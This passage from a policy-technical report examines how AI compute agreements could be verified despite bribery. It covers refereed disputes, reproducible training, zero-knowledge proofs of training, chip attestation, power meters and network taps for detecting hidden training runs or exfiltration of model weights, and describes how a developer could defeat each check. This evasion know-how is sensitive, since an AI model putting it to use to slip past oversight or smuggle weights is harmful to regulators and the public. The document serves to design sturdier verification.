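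Two of the main technical proposals for compute agreements, one by Shavit and one by Baker and colleagues, focus more on theft than on false verdicts. Neither gives a way to calculate how much protection would remain if some inspectors were corrupt.

Interviews with a developer's staff could provide evidence that doesn't depend on the chip count or the committee's vote. But the developer, or its government, might punish anyone who talks. Chassang and Padró i Miquel study this problem in a model where a wrongdoer can credibly threaten to retaliate against likely whistleblowers. If inspectors interview one engineer on Monday and search an undeclared building on Tuesday, her employer will suspect her. Inspectors could protect her by interviewing many employees in private and searching some buildings at random.

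## Disputes that one honest verifier can win

If three of the five verifiers in the worked case have taken bribes, the other two can be right about segment 417 and still lose the vote. They would win if the agency checked who was right instead of counting votes, but replaying the segment takes 21,600 chip-hours, and the developer could bribe whoever does it. Refereed delegation narrows the dispute to a piece of work small enough for almost anyone to check.

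### Halving the disagreement

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) credits the method to Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, who designed it for a client that sends one computation to several cloud providers. Suppose two providers start from the same state and finish with different results. At some step, they must have agreed on the state beforehand and disagreed afterwards. At least one of them did that step wrongly, and a referee can repeat it to see which.

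Suppose a challenger has rerun the whole declared job of 1,000 segments, and segment 417 is the first one the developer invented. Each side has a hash for the state after every segment. They agree on the starting weights and disagree on the finished model. The referee first compares the hashes after segment 500. These differ, so the disagreement began in the first half. The hashes after segment 250 match, so it began between 250 and 500. The referee then compares the hashes after segments 375, 437, 406, 421, 413, 417, 415 and 416. After ten comparisons in all, the referee knows that the two sides agree on the state before segment 417 and disagree on the state after it. Ten comparisons are always enough for 1,000 segments, because ten halvings can separate 1,024 possibilities.

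A challenger in a compute audit can skip those rounds. The developer has already committed to every saved state, so a challenger that replays only segment 417 starts from a state both sides accept. The replay costs $43,200, whereas rerunning the whole job would cost $43.2 million.

The search then continues inside the segment. If the segment contains 1,000 training steps, each of which updates the model on one batch of data, ten more rounds isolate a single step. The developer has to supply hashes for the states in between. Whatever hashes it supplies, at least one step in its account must be false, because the segment starts from a genuine state and ends in an invented one. If the developer stops answering, it loses when the time limit expires.

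One training step of this job would still take a single chip 21.6 hours, and the model wouldn't fit in the chip's memory. Arun and colleagues therefore divide the step into operators, such as the multiplication of two matrices. Each side sends a hash of every operator's inputs and outputs, and the referee looks for the first hash that differs. The dispute ends there if one side has connected the operators differently from the declared model or can't show that an input came from the agreed state. Otherwise the referee recomputes that one operator, which Arun and colleagues say takes about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model. At that ratio, the referee in the worked case would need one chip for about 13 minutes.

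They also drop the halving. Hashes are short enough for each side to send up to 100 at once, which reduces the number of rounds. The two sides still have to rerun parts of the training to produce the finer hashes. Saving 20 states at each level keeps the rerun to less than 6% of the job. Saving 100 cuts it to about 1%, but storage for a model with eight billion parameters then rises from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes.

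### What the developer has to buy

Under majority voting, the developer needs three votes out of five. In a refereed dispute, it has to buy every challenger capable of replaying the segments, or else the referee. If there are n challengers, buying them all is unprofitable when:

n(pL + R − c) > V

As before, p is the chance of exposure, L is what a challenger would lose if exposed, and V is the value of the false report. R is the reward for winning a dispute, which a bribed challenger gives up, and c is the $432,000 the challenger saves by not doing its ten replays.

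With five challengers and a report worth $17.3 million, a reward of about $3.9 million is enough even if the challengers put down no deposit. With 20 challengers, about $1.3 million is enough. The agency can take the reward from the developer's deposit, since a challenger collects it only after proving the report false.

If the developer bribes every challenger, they all agree with its report and no dispute reaches the referee. The developer can also bribe the inspector who counts its chips. The job it declares can then be genuine, so even an honest challenger has nothing to dispute.

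### From rational networks to Verde

*How to verify computation with a rational network* (Jain, Saxena and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar method for a network of people who work for money. A prover posts an answer and a deposit, and a small group of randomly chosen challengers checks the answer. Any challenger who objects plays a "verification game" against the prover, and the rest of the network only checks that both follow the rules.

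The simplest game concerns the product of two matrices. The challenger names one wrong entry and lists the running totals that lead to the right value. The prover must then point to a mistake in that list. The network settles the dispute with one multiplication and one addition, however large the matrices are.

The loser forfeits its deposit, and half of it goes to the winner. Jain and colleagues set the minimum deposit at four times the cost of playing the game or four times the network's fees, whichever is larger, so that a winner gets back at least twice what it spent. If the ten replays are the main cost in the worked case, the deposit would be about $1.7 million and the winner would receive $864,000. That covers the cost of the replays, but a developer that can offer each of five challengers almost $3.5 million would easily outbid the reward.

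After a false alarm, their protocol returns to the checking stage instead of accepting the answer. This rule also prevents a developer that pays bribes from benefiting from a staged challenge. The developer could have a friendly company challenge segment 417 and lose on purpose, for example by endorsing the invented states partway through the dispute. If one failed challenge settled the matter, that loss would make the false report look more trustworthy.

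Truebit, the protocol that plants deliberate errors to keep verifiers working, settles disputes in much the same way. In *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017) credit the search to Canetti, Riva and Rothblum and say they later found it independently, partly in the 2016 paper, which Teutsch co-wrote. In Truebit's version, one side posts several states per round and the other picks the first one it disputes. With ten states per round, three rounds would locate one segment among 1,000. Teutsch and Reitwießner object to the assumption that at least one participant is honest, because they think a person who checks other people's work for nothing "most likely does not exist" in a large public system.

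Arun and colleagues extended the method to neural network training. Most of them work at Gensyn, a company that brokers machine-learning work on untrusted computers. If at least one party is honest, the referee accepts the honest result and can prove that every party with a different result was wrong. If all the parties lie and give different results, the referee exposes all but one and accepts the remaining false result.

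Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026), in *Refereed Learning*, apply the idea to a different problem, in which a learner must choose the more accurate of two models without seeing inside either, and finding one correct answer may take an expensive laboratory experiment. Two provers report what the models predict and what the correct answers are. If their reports conflict, the learner checks one disputed value and then relies on the prover that got it right. With that single check, the learner can very probably pick a model whose error is at most slightly larger than the better one's. However, the provers may need an amount of work that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and Canetti and colleagues show that this is unavoidable in general.

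This could help a regulator judge claims about what a model can do, but it doesn't measure how much computation went into the model. The guarantee assumes that one prover is honest. Canetti and colleagues think such protocols often still work when both provers are self-interested, as long as their goals conflict. Two contractors paid by the same developer would not meet that condition.

### Why honest replays disagree

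The search for the first difference works only if honest parties get exactly the same numbers. Usually they don't, because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits computes (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because rounding removes each 0.4, but it computes 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101.

A training step adds up huge quantities of numbers, and a chip splits the work among thousands of small processors. Types of chip differ in how many processors and how much fast memory they have, so they split the work differently and add the numbers in a different order. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained the same models on three types of Nvidia chip for *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*. Even with the same software, the same random seed and every available setting for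 repeatable results, the weights drifted apart as training went on. Two honest parties comparing hashes under these conditions would probably disagree at the first step, and each would seem to have caught the other cheating.

### Making the numbers match

Arun and colleagues force every chip to add numbers in the same order. Their software library, RepOps, lets a chip calculate the entries of a matrix product in parallel but adds up the terms of each entry one after another. Because the chip does less at once, training a Llama model with one billion parameters took 67% longer on an A100, a data-centre chip, and 374% longer on the older T4. Fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter model took 126% longer on a larger A100.

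The developer would have to train this way too, or its states wouldn't match. An extra 67% would stretch the declared job in the worked case from 90 days to 150 and use another $29 million of chip time, more than the hidden run is worth. RepOps also works only within a single chip and at 32-bit precision, whereas developers often train at lower precision to save time and memory, and spread large jobs over many chips. Arun and colleagues expect the same principle to work across many chips but haven't built that version.

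Srivastava and colleagues let each chip add numbers in its own order. The trainer calculates at a higher precision than the model needs and rounds the result after each layer, which removes most of the small differences between chips. Occasionally, two chips' results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, so one rounds up and the other down. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded values close to a boundary, and the auditor copies those choices.

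This gave identical weights on all three types of chip, both for an image model with 23 million parameters and for GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step, but nobody could tell in advance which ones, so the trainer logged far more.

For GPT-2, the compressed log took about 18 megabytes per step, or 35 kilobytes per token. A job the size of the worked case might use ten trillion tokens, and its log would fill about 350,000 terabytes even if its layers were no larger than GPT-2's. The developer might avoid most of this storage by rerunning and logging only the ten sampled segments, because Srivastava and colleagues found that chips of the same type repeat their own results. They haven't adapted the method to training across many chips.

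A dishonest trainer could also choose its rounding directions to steer the model. Srivastava and colleagues argue that it would have little room to do so, because it must still use the declared data and settings and can choose freely only where the auditor's value lies close to a rounding boundary. Arun and colleagues raise the more basic objection that nothing guarantees the differences between chips will always be small enough for rounding to remove.

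### Allowing a margin

The original proof-of-learning scheme, which Jia and colleagues published in 2021, allows for differences between replays. The verifier measures the distance between the weights it reaches and the weights the developer declared, and accepts the segment if the distance is small enough. The threshold has to be wide enough to cover ordinary differences between chips, and later researchers found that a dishonest trainer could submit false work that stays within it.

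Su and colleagues compare gradients instead of weights. A gradient lists how much, and in which direction, a small change in each weight would alter the model's error. Their verifier replays a segment from its committed starting state, then calculates two gradients on the same batch of data, one at the end state it reached and one at the end state the developer declared. It sorts the differences between the two gradients by size and compares them with limits at about 20 points, from smallest to largest. This profile is more likely than a single overall distance to reveal a large change to a few weights.

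The researchers set the limits by running honest training on ten types of chip, recording the largest differences and multiplying them by a safety factor of three. Even without the safety factor, the limits rejected at most 0.43% of honest steps in any test. With it, limits reused after a change to the data, settings or chip rejected 0.055% of honest segments on average and 1.1% in the worst case.

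The researchers then simulated a dishonest trainer by leaving out a tenth of each batch, reusing an old gradient, training at lower precision than declared and altering the training data. The verifier caught every instance in the segments it replayed, and the differences were typically hundreds to millions of times the limit.

In a harder test, the trainer knew the limits and stayed inside them while trying to make the model give wrong answers to a few chosen inputs. With no check, the attack worked on 86% of the inputs for a language model and on all of them for two other models. Su and colleagues repeated the attack against their gradient limits and against a distance test modelled on proof of learning.

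| Training steps per replay | Qwen3-4B, distance test | BERT-large, distance test | ResNet-152, distance test | All three, gradient limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2% | 60% | 0% |
| 10 | 5% | 4% | 100% | 0% |
| 400 | 31% | 11% | 100% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 11% | 100% | 0% |

The percentages are the share of attacks that succeeded. Honest runs differ more over longer replays, so the distance test needs a wider margin, and more attacks fall within it.

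When a committee of five checked 5% of a run in segments of 2,000 steps, the whole process took 14.3% more computation than training without checks, not counting the one-off computation needed to set the limits. Su and colleagues estimate that the rounding method would need nearly five times as much extra computation and over 1,000 times as much storage in the same setting.

These are good results, but they come from fine-tuning fairly small models, and the 14.3% figure comes from training 25 million parameters on one consumer graphics card. Su and colleagues claim to detect only deviations that show up in the gradient. They also exclude attacks on the optimizer's state, the running averages that many training methods use to decide the size of each update. They designed both the test and the attacks on it, whereas other people exposed the flaws in proof of learning.

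### An excuse for a bribed verifier

The choice between exact replay and a margin also affects how easily an agency can punish a bribed verifier. None of these researchers discusses this, but it follows from how their methods work.

Suppose each verifier must sign the hash of the end state it reached. With exact replay, a verifier that approves segment 417 must sign the hash of the state the developer invented. A faulty chip or a wrong setting could produce a wrong state, but practically never that particular one. The signature therefore shows that the verifier copied the hash instead of reporting its own result. It may have been lazy rather than bribed, but it can't claim an honest mistake.

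When replays only have to match within a margin, honest verifiers reach slightly different states and sign different hashes. A bribed verifier can therefore take the developer's invented state, change a few digits and present the result as its own replay. If a later replay reaches a different state, the verifier can blame its chips or software. This excuse is weak if the false state is off by hundreds of times the margin, as a crudely invented one would probably be, but much more plausible if it is only slightly outside the margin.

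In the worked case, a potential loss of about $9 million is enough to deter each verifier when the agency replays two of the ten sampled segments itself. If the excuse works half the time, the required loss doubles to $18 million.

A hostile verifier can use the same excuse to fail a genuine segment. Su and colleagues found false rejection rates of up to 1.1%. At that rate, an honest report would fail at least one of ten replays about 10% of the time, so punishing verifiers for a single false alarm would punish honest ones too.

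Margins also make a disputed step harder to find. Two honest parties' results differ slightly at every point, so the referee can't locate the step by looking for the first difference. The referee would need a separate limit for each operator, and a developer might stay within every limit while small errors accumulated over the whole segment.

### What an honest challenger depends on

Even with exact replay, a challenger who is right can still lose if it can't get the evidence. Arun and colleagues note that a common optimizer stores twice as much data as the weights. At 32-bit precision, each saved state of a model with 500 billion parameters would take about six terabytes, and 1,000 of them would take about 6,000 terabytes. The developer has to keep them all until the last date for a challenge. If it can't produce one, the agency should treat the developer's report on that segment as false.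 Otherwise, the developer could delete the evidence instead of bribing anyone. The developer might also claim to have sent files that never arrived. Sending all files through the agency, which can record what it received and when, would settle such disputes.

The challenge also has to reach the referee. Teutsch and Reitwießner warn that if challenges are blocked, "catastrophic, bogus solutions" could be accepted. They assume this won't happen on Ethereum, because the computers that run it can't easily tell which messages to suppress. An official who receives complaints at a compute agency can immediately tell which messages are challenges. If they all go to her, the developer needs to bribe only one person. Challengers could instead file with several bodies at once, and the agency could suspend approval as soon as any of them received a challenge.

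Deadlines can also block a challenge. A verifier with 100 chips needs nine days to replay one segment, so a one-week limit would expire before the verifier had found anything.

Somebody also has to pay challengers when nobody cheats. Jain and colleagues give an example in which the prize for finding an error is 50 times the pay for a check. If a challenger thinks the chance of an error is one in 5,000, the prize adds only 1% to its expected earnings. Their scheme therefore pays the chosen challengers a basic fee even if they find nothing, but challengers may still be tempted to collect the fee without checking. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that verifying a task, including the prizes for finding planted errors, would cost between 5 and 50 times as much as the task itself. For the ten sampled segments, that would be between $2.2 million and $21.6 million.

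*A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) replaces the planted errors with evidence that each party did its own work. Every party mixes a secret into its record of the computation, publishes a hash of the whole record and reveals one randomly chosen entry. This stops parties from sharing results. It would be less effective against bribery, because a developer could give a bribed verifier the states it needed to build a convincing record. Arun and colleagues leave the question of pay open.

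The referee must also be honest, but this is easier to ensure than in Dong and colleagues' contracts, where a third party had to repeat the whole task. Spending 13 minutes checking one operator on a $2-an-hour chip costs about 43 cents. The agency could have 101 people do the check separately for $44, and it could publish the operator's inputs and outputs so that anyone could check the ruling. A referee who sold a false ruling would almost certainly be caught. Publication would reveal a small piece of the model, probably tens of megabytes, but only in a dispute.

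### Who may see the model

A referee needs only that small piece, but a challenger needs the entire model, along with the code and the data for the segment it replays. Neither method for comparing replays on different chips avoids this disclosure. Srivastava and colleagues say theirs works for a closed model only if the developer trusts the auditors with the weights. The method from Su and colleagues requires the client to publish the initial model and the training data, and it offers no privacy during an audit.

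A frontier developer will therefore want very few challengers. The table shows what happens if the chance of exposure is 0.1, there is no reward for winning a dispute, and one challenger in 20 would report a bribe.

| Challengers with access | Loss per challenger needed to deter bribes worth $17.3 million in total | Chance that nobody reports an offer made to all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $86 million | 90% |
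| 3 | $58 million | 86% |
| 8 | $22 million | 66% |
| 20 | $8.6 million | 36% |

Bribing three challengers costs the developer as much as buying three votes on a committee of five, so the better procedure doesn't make bribery more expensive. With only two challengers, bribery costs less. A reward for winning a dispute would help, but it would have to be larger when there are fewer challengers.

Srivastava and colleagues imagine two competing companies auditing each other for a client that trusts both, but a frontier developer would object to a rival having its weights. The agency could try to limit the damage by giving outsiders only segments from early in training, when the model is less valuable, but the developer would then know it could safely fake the later ones.

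Running the replays on an isolated cluster would allow a longer list. Refereed disputes make this arrangement more useful because a challenger that finds a mismatch can prove it without taking the model out of the cluster. The two sides can search for the disputed operator inside the cluster and release only that operator. The developer could still bribe whoever runs the cluster. Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to admit anyone, but they are still far too slow for a training run of this size.

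## Proofs, signed chip records and physical measurements

Even a refereed dispute requires someone to replay a segment first, and the developer can try to bribe everyone who can do this. Evidence that anyone can check, or that comes directly from a machine, could make those people unnecessary. But someone still has to write the proof software, make the chips and install the instruments, and the developer can try to bribe them instead.

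### Proving a training step

A zero-knowledge proof of training shows that each model update followed from the committed weights and data, without revealing them. Anyone can check the proof within seconds, so nobody has to rely on a verifier's verdict. If all five verifiers in the worked case took bribes to accept an invalid proof, an outsider could quickly show that they had lied.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how such proofs work. The developer rewrites the computation as equations between whole numbers and commits to the weights and all the intermediate values. Most of the equations are the long sums that make up matrix multiplication. A procedure called sumcheck tests each sum in rounds. In each round the developer answers a random challenge and the number of terms left to check halves, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. A false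 total almost certainly leads to a contradiction. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, the developer commits to a table of valid inputs and outputs and proves that every pair it used is in the table.

Proving that training was done as reported takes far more computation than the training itself. Existing systems mostly prove a light form of fine-tuning, in which only a small add-on to the model changes. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, Xia and colleagues report that proving one step takes two to four minutes on a data-centre chip, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. For a seven-billion-parameter model, the proof uses about 2.9 terabytes of chip memory in total, and it fits on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the software handles one layer at a time.

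Proving the whole declared run in the worked case would cost about $43 billion if proving costs 1,000 times as much as training. But the developer could commit to the model's state after every training step and prove only a random sample of steps. Training one step costs about $43, so proving ten would cost $432,000, the same as ten full replays by one verifier. The ten proofs would catch the fraud as often as the replays, because the developer skipped 40% of the steps. Nobody has shown that the 1,000-fold ratio holds for full training of a frontier model, and Baker and colleagues earlier estimated the ratio at about 500,000.

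Xia and colleagues also describe a proof that needs less computation and shows that a committed model reaches a claimed score on inputs an auditor chose. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the main calculations take about two minutes to prove. Neither the computation it needs nor its result depends on how long the developer trained the model, so this proof can't establish how much compute the training used.

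### A blueprint for frontier training

Existing systems prove a simplified version of the computation that uses whole numbers, whereas chips train models with rounded decimals. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed a way to check the chips' actual arithmetic. They estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months to build and add a single-digit percentage to the cost of training. Their scheme works as follows:

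1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that covers its data, its starting weights and a private description of the training procedure. It can also commit to a maximum number of operations.
2. The auditor picks random items from the data. The developer trains on them for one step and proves that it followed the procedure.
3. During the run, the chips hash six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step. A device that the auditor installed hashes the traffic between machines.
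4. The auditor signs the latest hashes to fix them, then reveals a random choice of steps and values to check.
5. The developer reruns those steps on its own chips. It then proves that the chosen values match the earlier hashes and that the arithmetic behind them is right. Each proof also updates a count of operations, which can't exceed the declared maximum.

Checking only a sample of values saves most of the work. If 1% of the values are wrong, a sample of 4,605 will almost certainly include at least one of them. If only one value in 10,000 is wrong, a sample of that size would miss the errors about 63% of the time, but a developer saves hardly any compute by falsifying so few values.

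Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate a training overhead of about 2% to 10%. Most of it comes from making the chips' calculations exactly reproducible, which added 1.6% to 8.2% for a seven-billion-parameter model on eight chips. The rest comes from hashing, and assumes software that nobody has yet optimised. The proofs require additional computation: by the blueprint's figures, proving one step of a 405-billion-parameter model would take 1,024 chips about seven hours. That is about $15,000 at the worked case's prices, so proving ten steps would cost less than ten replays.

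The blueprint lists thirteen open problems, and three of them could delay the whole project. The backward pass, the calculation that determines how to change each weight, currently runs 23% to 82% slower in the model's attention layers when it has to be exactly repeatable. The auditor also needs a reliable way to match the bytes on a network cable to the numbers inside the model. And nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of a full backward pass in the arithmetic that chips use. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this proof the riskiest milestone and accept that a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol.

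The scheme doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or models that send each token through only some of their parts. Many frontier developers use at least one of these, so 36 months may be too short even if the three main problems can be solved.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof establishes only that the computation satisfies the equations in the proof software. If the software never checks that each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, a developer can invent the starting weights and still obtain a valid proof. A programmer might leave such a gap by accident or for money, and every verifier using the software would then accept the false proof. Making the software public helps, because anyone can look for gaps and an agency can pay people who find them.

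*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites research on another weakness, in which a "hollow" model passes proofs of inference (running a finished model) with little computation. A proof can therefore confirm that a model ran without confirming that the work was as demanding as the developer implied.

The blueprint also depends on the auditor's network device. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that without it, the developer produces all the evidence itself and could publish consistent hashes for computations that never took place. The developer could bribe the technician who installs the device, or the official who keeps the random choice of steps secret until the hashes are fixed.

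Proofs also cannot correct a false chip count from a bribed inspector. If the inspector leaves out 4,000 chips, the developer can still give valid proofs for every segment it declares, without declaring the work done on those chips.

### From the factory key to the signed record

Chip attestations are much cheaper than mathematical proofs. They rely on trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip like those that could let a verifier sell a secret vote. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, describes how a signature from such a chip gets its authority:

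1. The manufacturer puts a unique secret key in each chip and issues certificates that link the chip's keys to the company's own root key.
2. When the machine starts, it hashes each layer of software as it loads and stores the results where later software can't change them.
3. A verifier sends a random number. The chip signs a report containing that number and the hashes, so the developer can't pass off an old report as a new one.
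4. The verifier checks the signature and follows the certificates back to the manufacturer. It then compares the hashes with those of the approved software and checks that the firmware has no known flaws.

If the approved software counts operations, the chip can sign the total, and the verifier doesn't have to replay anything to read it.

But anyone who holds a chip's key, or can certify a new key, can sign reports for work that no chip did. The developer in the worked case could therefore buy signed records for its 400 missing segments from one employee of the chipmaker. The company would risk its whole business by forging records, but the employee might accept the $300,000 that was enough to bribe an engineer in the earlier example. A government could also order a chipmaker in its own country to cooperate, without paying anyone.

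The developer has the chips in its own building, where it can attack them unobserved for months. Researchers have repeatedly broken protections of this kind. Gloria Z notes that the protections' designers mainly wanted to keep out dishonest system administrators, whereas a treaty would need protections that can withstand a state that owns the hardware and may have influence over its manufacturer.

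Some AI chips, including Nvidia's H100, can already attest to the software they load. Counting everything a chip does is harder, and Kimpson and colleagues wrote in late 2026 that the attested monitoring firmware and tamper-resistant connections this requires "do not yet exist". Current attestations may cover only one virtual machine, a software-defined computer that shares the hardware with others. Gloria Z explains that an operator could show the auditor an approved machine while secretly running another. Hidden machines using 1% of the capacity of 10,000 chips could perform about 10²⁴ operations in 100 days.

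### Sealed processors and several signatures

Petrie and colleagues propose sealed processors that would share a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip and monitor everything that enters or leaves it. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the keys used to sign records and could also destroy the chip. The processors could show that a model took less than a stated amount of compute without revealing the exact figure.

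The chips could also enforce rules. The chip's owner could set those rules, or a group of states could set them and change them only by agreement. A chip might stop working unless it received an approved update every three months or so. The design would be open to inspection, and all the parties would monitor the factories.

Everyone would have to trust these enclosures instead of the chipmaker. A developer could then bribe someone at the factory that makes them or the people who approve updates. Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to compromise on security. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that custom verification chips would take six to ten years to reach regulators.

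Requiring several signatures on each update or compute record makes a single bribe less useful, but it can let one corrupt signer obstruct an honest developer. For example, there might be five signers who each have an independent 10% chance of being corrupt, and a corrupt signer may approve something false or refuse to approve something true.

| Signatures required | Chance that corrupt signers can approve a false record | Chance that they can block a true one |
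|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

The signers also need evidence of their own. If all five sign whatever total the chip reports, they will sign a forged total even if they are all honest.

### What a power meter can rule out

Instruments outside the chip don't depend on the chipmaker's keys. Power meters are the simplest, since every operation uses energy. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden work a developer could do without the meter showing more electricity than its declared work could explain. Leaving aside cooling and other overheads, the limit is:

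hidden work ÷ capacity = h × (r₁ − r₀) ÷ r

Here h is the declared work as a fraction of the machines' peak capacity. The declared work uses between r₀ and r₁ units of energy per operation, and the hidden work uses r. Suppose h is 0.4, r₀ is 1, r₁ is 1.5 and r is 0.5. A developer can run its declared work at r₀ while the verifier assumes r₁, and use the energy difference for hidden work equal to 40% of capacity. The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

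Measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips gave a worst-case limit on hidden work of 116% of capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a simpler number format that the chip processes faster. One deceptive schedule could hide at least 41%. The limit fell to 5.9% under the strictest extra conditions, such as letting the verifier rerun the declared work and observe how the chips operate.

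The hidden run in the worked case equals about 16% of peak capacity. If those limits applied to the developer's chips, only the strictest version would rule it out. But Kimpson and colleagues assume that the declared work took place. The hidden run replaces 400 declared segments that never ran, so it can use exactly the electricity they would have used. The agency would have to detect the missing segments some other way before the power readings were much use. It would also have to trust whoever installed the meters.

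### Trapping the result inside the building

An agency could let a hidden run happen but stop the developer from moving the resulting model off the machines that trained it. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, presented at the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, proposes isolating the developer's machines so that all their traffic passes through a device the verifier controls. The device records commitments to the encrypted traffic. The verifier later picks outputs at random, and the developer must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts them well. Any part of the outputs that the computation can't predict might contain hidden information.

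If the permitted computation gives a token a probability of p, the token contains −log₂ p bits of unexplained information. That is one bit at p = 0.5 and about 0.0145 bits at p = 0.99. Suppose the developer wants to smuggle out a 100-billion-parameter model, stored in 800 billion bits, and its machines send out a million tokens a second. This would take about nine days at one unexplained bit per token and almost 640 days at 0.0145 bits.

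Exact recomputation would leave even less room for misreporting. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* finds that widely used software for running models produces repeatable outputs without slower settings, under certain conditions, if the verifier has the right information. The same methods may also help against the theft of model weights. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, study attackers who control a server and hide a model's weights in its outputs.

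Someone has to do the recomputation without exposing the developer's secrets. Under the ICML design, the developer can do it in an enclosure the verifier controls, the verifier can do it in an enclosure the developer controls, or the parties can use zero-knowledge proofs. A zero-knowledge proof would leave the fewest people to bribe, but it currently requires the most computation.

*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes checking for a property that, it argues, running finished models naturally has and frontier training necessarily lacks. A verifier could then confirm, without learning confidential details, that no frontier training took place. This would suit a data centre that declares only inference, but it wouldn't help with the worked case, where the developer declares a training run.

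These designs need a recording device that the developer and the verifier both accept. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose putting network taps on every cable leaving the site. Simple optical splitters would copy the light in the fibre, so neither side would have to trust a processor made by the other. A gateway would also remove signals hidden in the timing of messages or in their headers. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

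The recorders capture only the data that passes through them. A bribed guard could let a technician connect an unrecorded cable, and a 400-gigabit-per-second link would transfer the 100-billion-parameter model in two seconds. The technician could also carry the model out on a drive in his pocket.

### A system for rivals that distrust each other's chips

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya, combines network taps with controlled recomputation. It assumes that a government and all its domestic companies may be working together to break an agreement, so it rejects any design in which both sides have to trust the same digital chip.

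The taps give the verifier hashes of the traffic, while the developer keeps the traffic itself. The verifier later picks random samples, and the developer loads them into an isolated evaluation room. Computers from both sides repeat the work and compare results, and only an answer in a format agreed beforehand leaves the room. Ideally, each tap would contain several simple devices from different supply chains, all hashing the same data. A developer that corrupted one supplier would then produce a mismatch instead of a false record.

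A bribed technician couldn't help much by unplugging a tap, because the verifier would notice the missing hashes. He would have to make the tap produce believable false hashes that pass later checks. But Cankaya warns that an attacker can build a copy of the whole system and practise on it in secret.

Cameras, sensors and guards would watch the equipment, since Cankaya doesn't expect tamper-proof seals to be good enough in the near future. In the draft, Cankaya worries that a hostile verifier could use compromised inspectors to steal secrets, and suggests having people from different backgrounds watch each other. The same arrangement would help against a developer that bribes a guard.

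A mismatch alone doesn't show whether someone cheated or a chip malfunctioned. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of one silent hardware error per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours, which would mean about 200 to 2,000 errors over the 21.6 million chip-hours in the worked case. An agency that treated every mismatch as fraud would soon accuse honest developers, but excusing them all would let cheats pass off fraud as hardware error. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch until they can attribute it to accident or malice, though whoever makes the final decision could be a target for bribes.

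Cankaya also doubts that total operations are enough to enforce an agreement, and wants evidence that identifies every piece of AI work. Such evidence would support a much wider set of rules, but the evaluation room would have to handle far more confidential data.

### Six layers

Baker and colleagues group the available evidence into six layers, which they describe as "largely independent". They think a full version of any one layer could verify an agreement by itself. The last column of the table is an inference from how each layer works.

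| Layer | Main weakness, according to Baker and colleagues | Whom a developer might bribe |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Serious security problems, including untrusted suppliers | A chipmaker's employee who can certify keys |
| Network taps | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips | The technician who connects them |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Unsolved technical problems; probably needs a trusted cluster as well | Whoever installs the sensors or runs the cluster |
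| Whistleblower programmes | Depend on how many people know and how loyal they are | The people who know, or the official who receives reports |
| Staff interviews | Depend on whether people can lie without detection | The staff or the interviewer |
| National intelligence | Other countries can't easily check the findings | An agent or analyst |

The three layers that rely on people need little new technology and could start fairly soon. Baker and colleagues expect that developers could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They still see value in combining them, because a developer that defeats one may not be able to defeat the others.

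### When separate checks share a weak point

Suppose an agency uses three checks, each with a 10% chance of missing the fraud in the worked case. If they fail independently, all three miss it only 0.1% of the time. If one official controls all three and takes a bribe, they can miss it every time. When the chance that this official is corrupt is s, the overall chance of missing the fraud is:

s + (1 − s) × 0.001

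If s is 5%, the result is about 5.1%, roughly 50 times the figure calculated for independent checks. Adding a fourth check under the same official lowers it only to 5.0%, while adding one outside his control lowers it to about 0.5%.

To find these weak points, an agency can list everyone each check depends on. That includes whoever made the equipment, installed it, holds its keys, chooses the samples, stores the records and reports the result. Anyone who appears under several checks deserves attention. The table gives this list for part of the worked case.

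| Person the developer bribes | Replay | Signed chip records | Traffic records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker's employee with a signing key | Unaffected | Defeated | Unaffected |
| Guard at the data centre | Unaffected | Defeated | Defeated |
| Official who chooses the samples | Defeated | Unaffected | Defeated |
| Official who keeps the list of chips | Defeated | Defeated | Defeated |
| Official who reports the combined result | Defeated | Defeated | Defeated |

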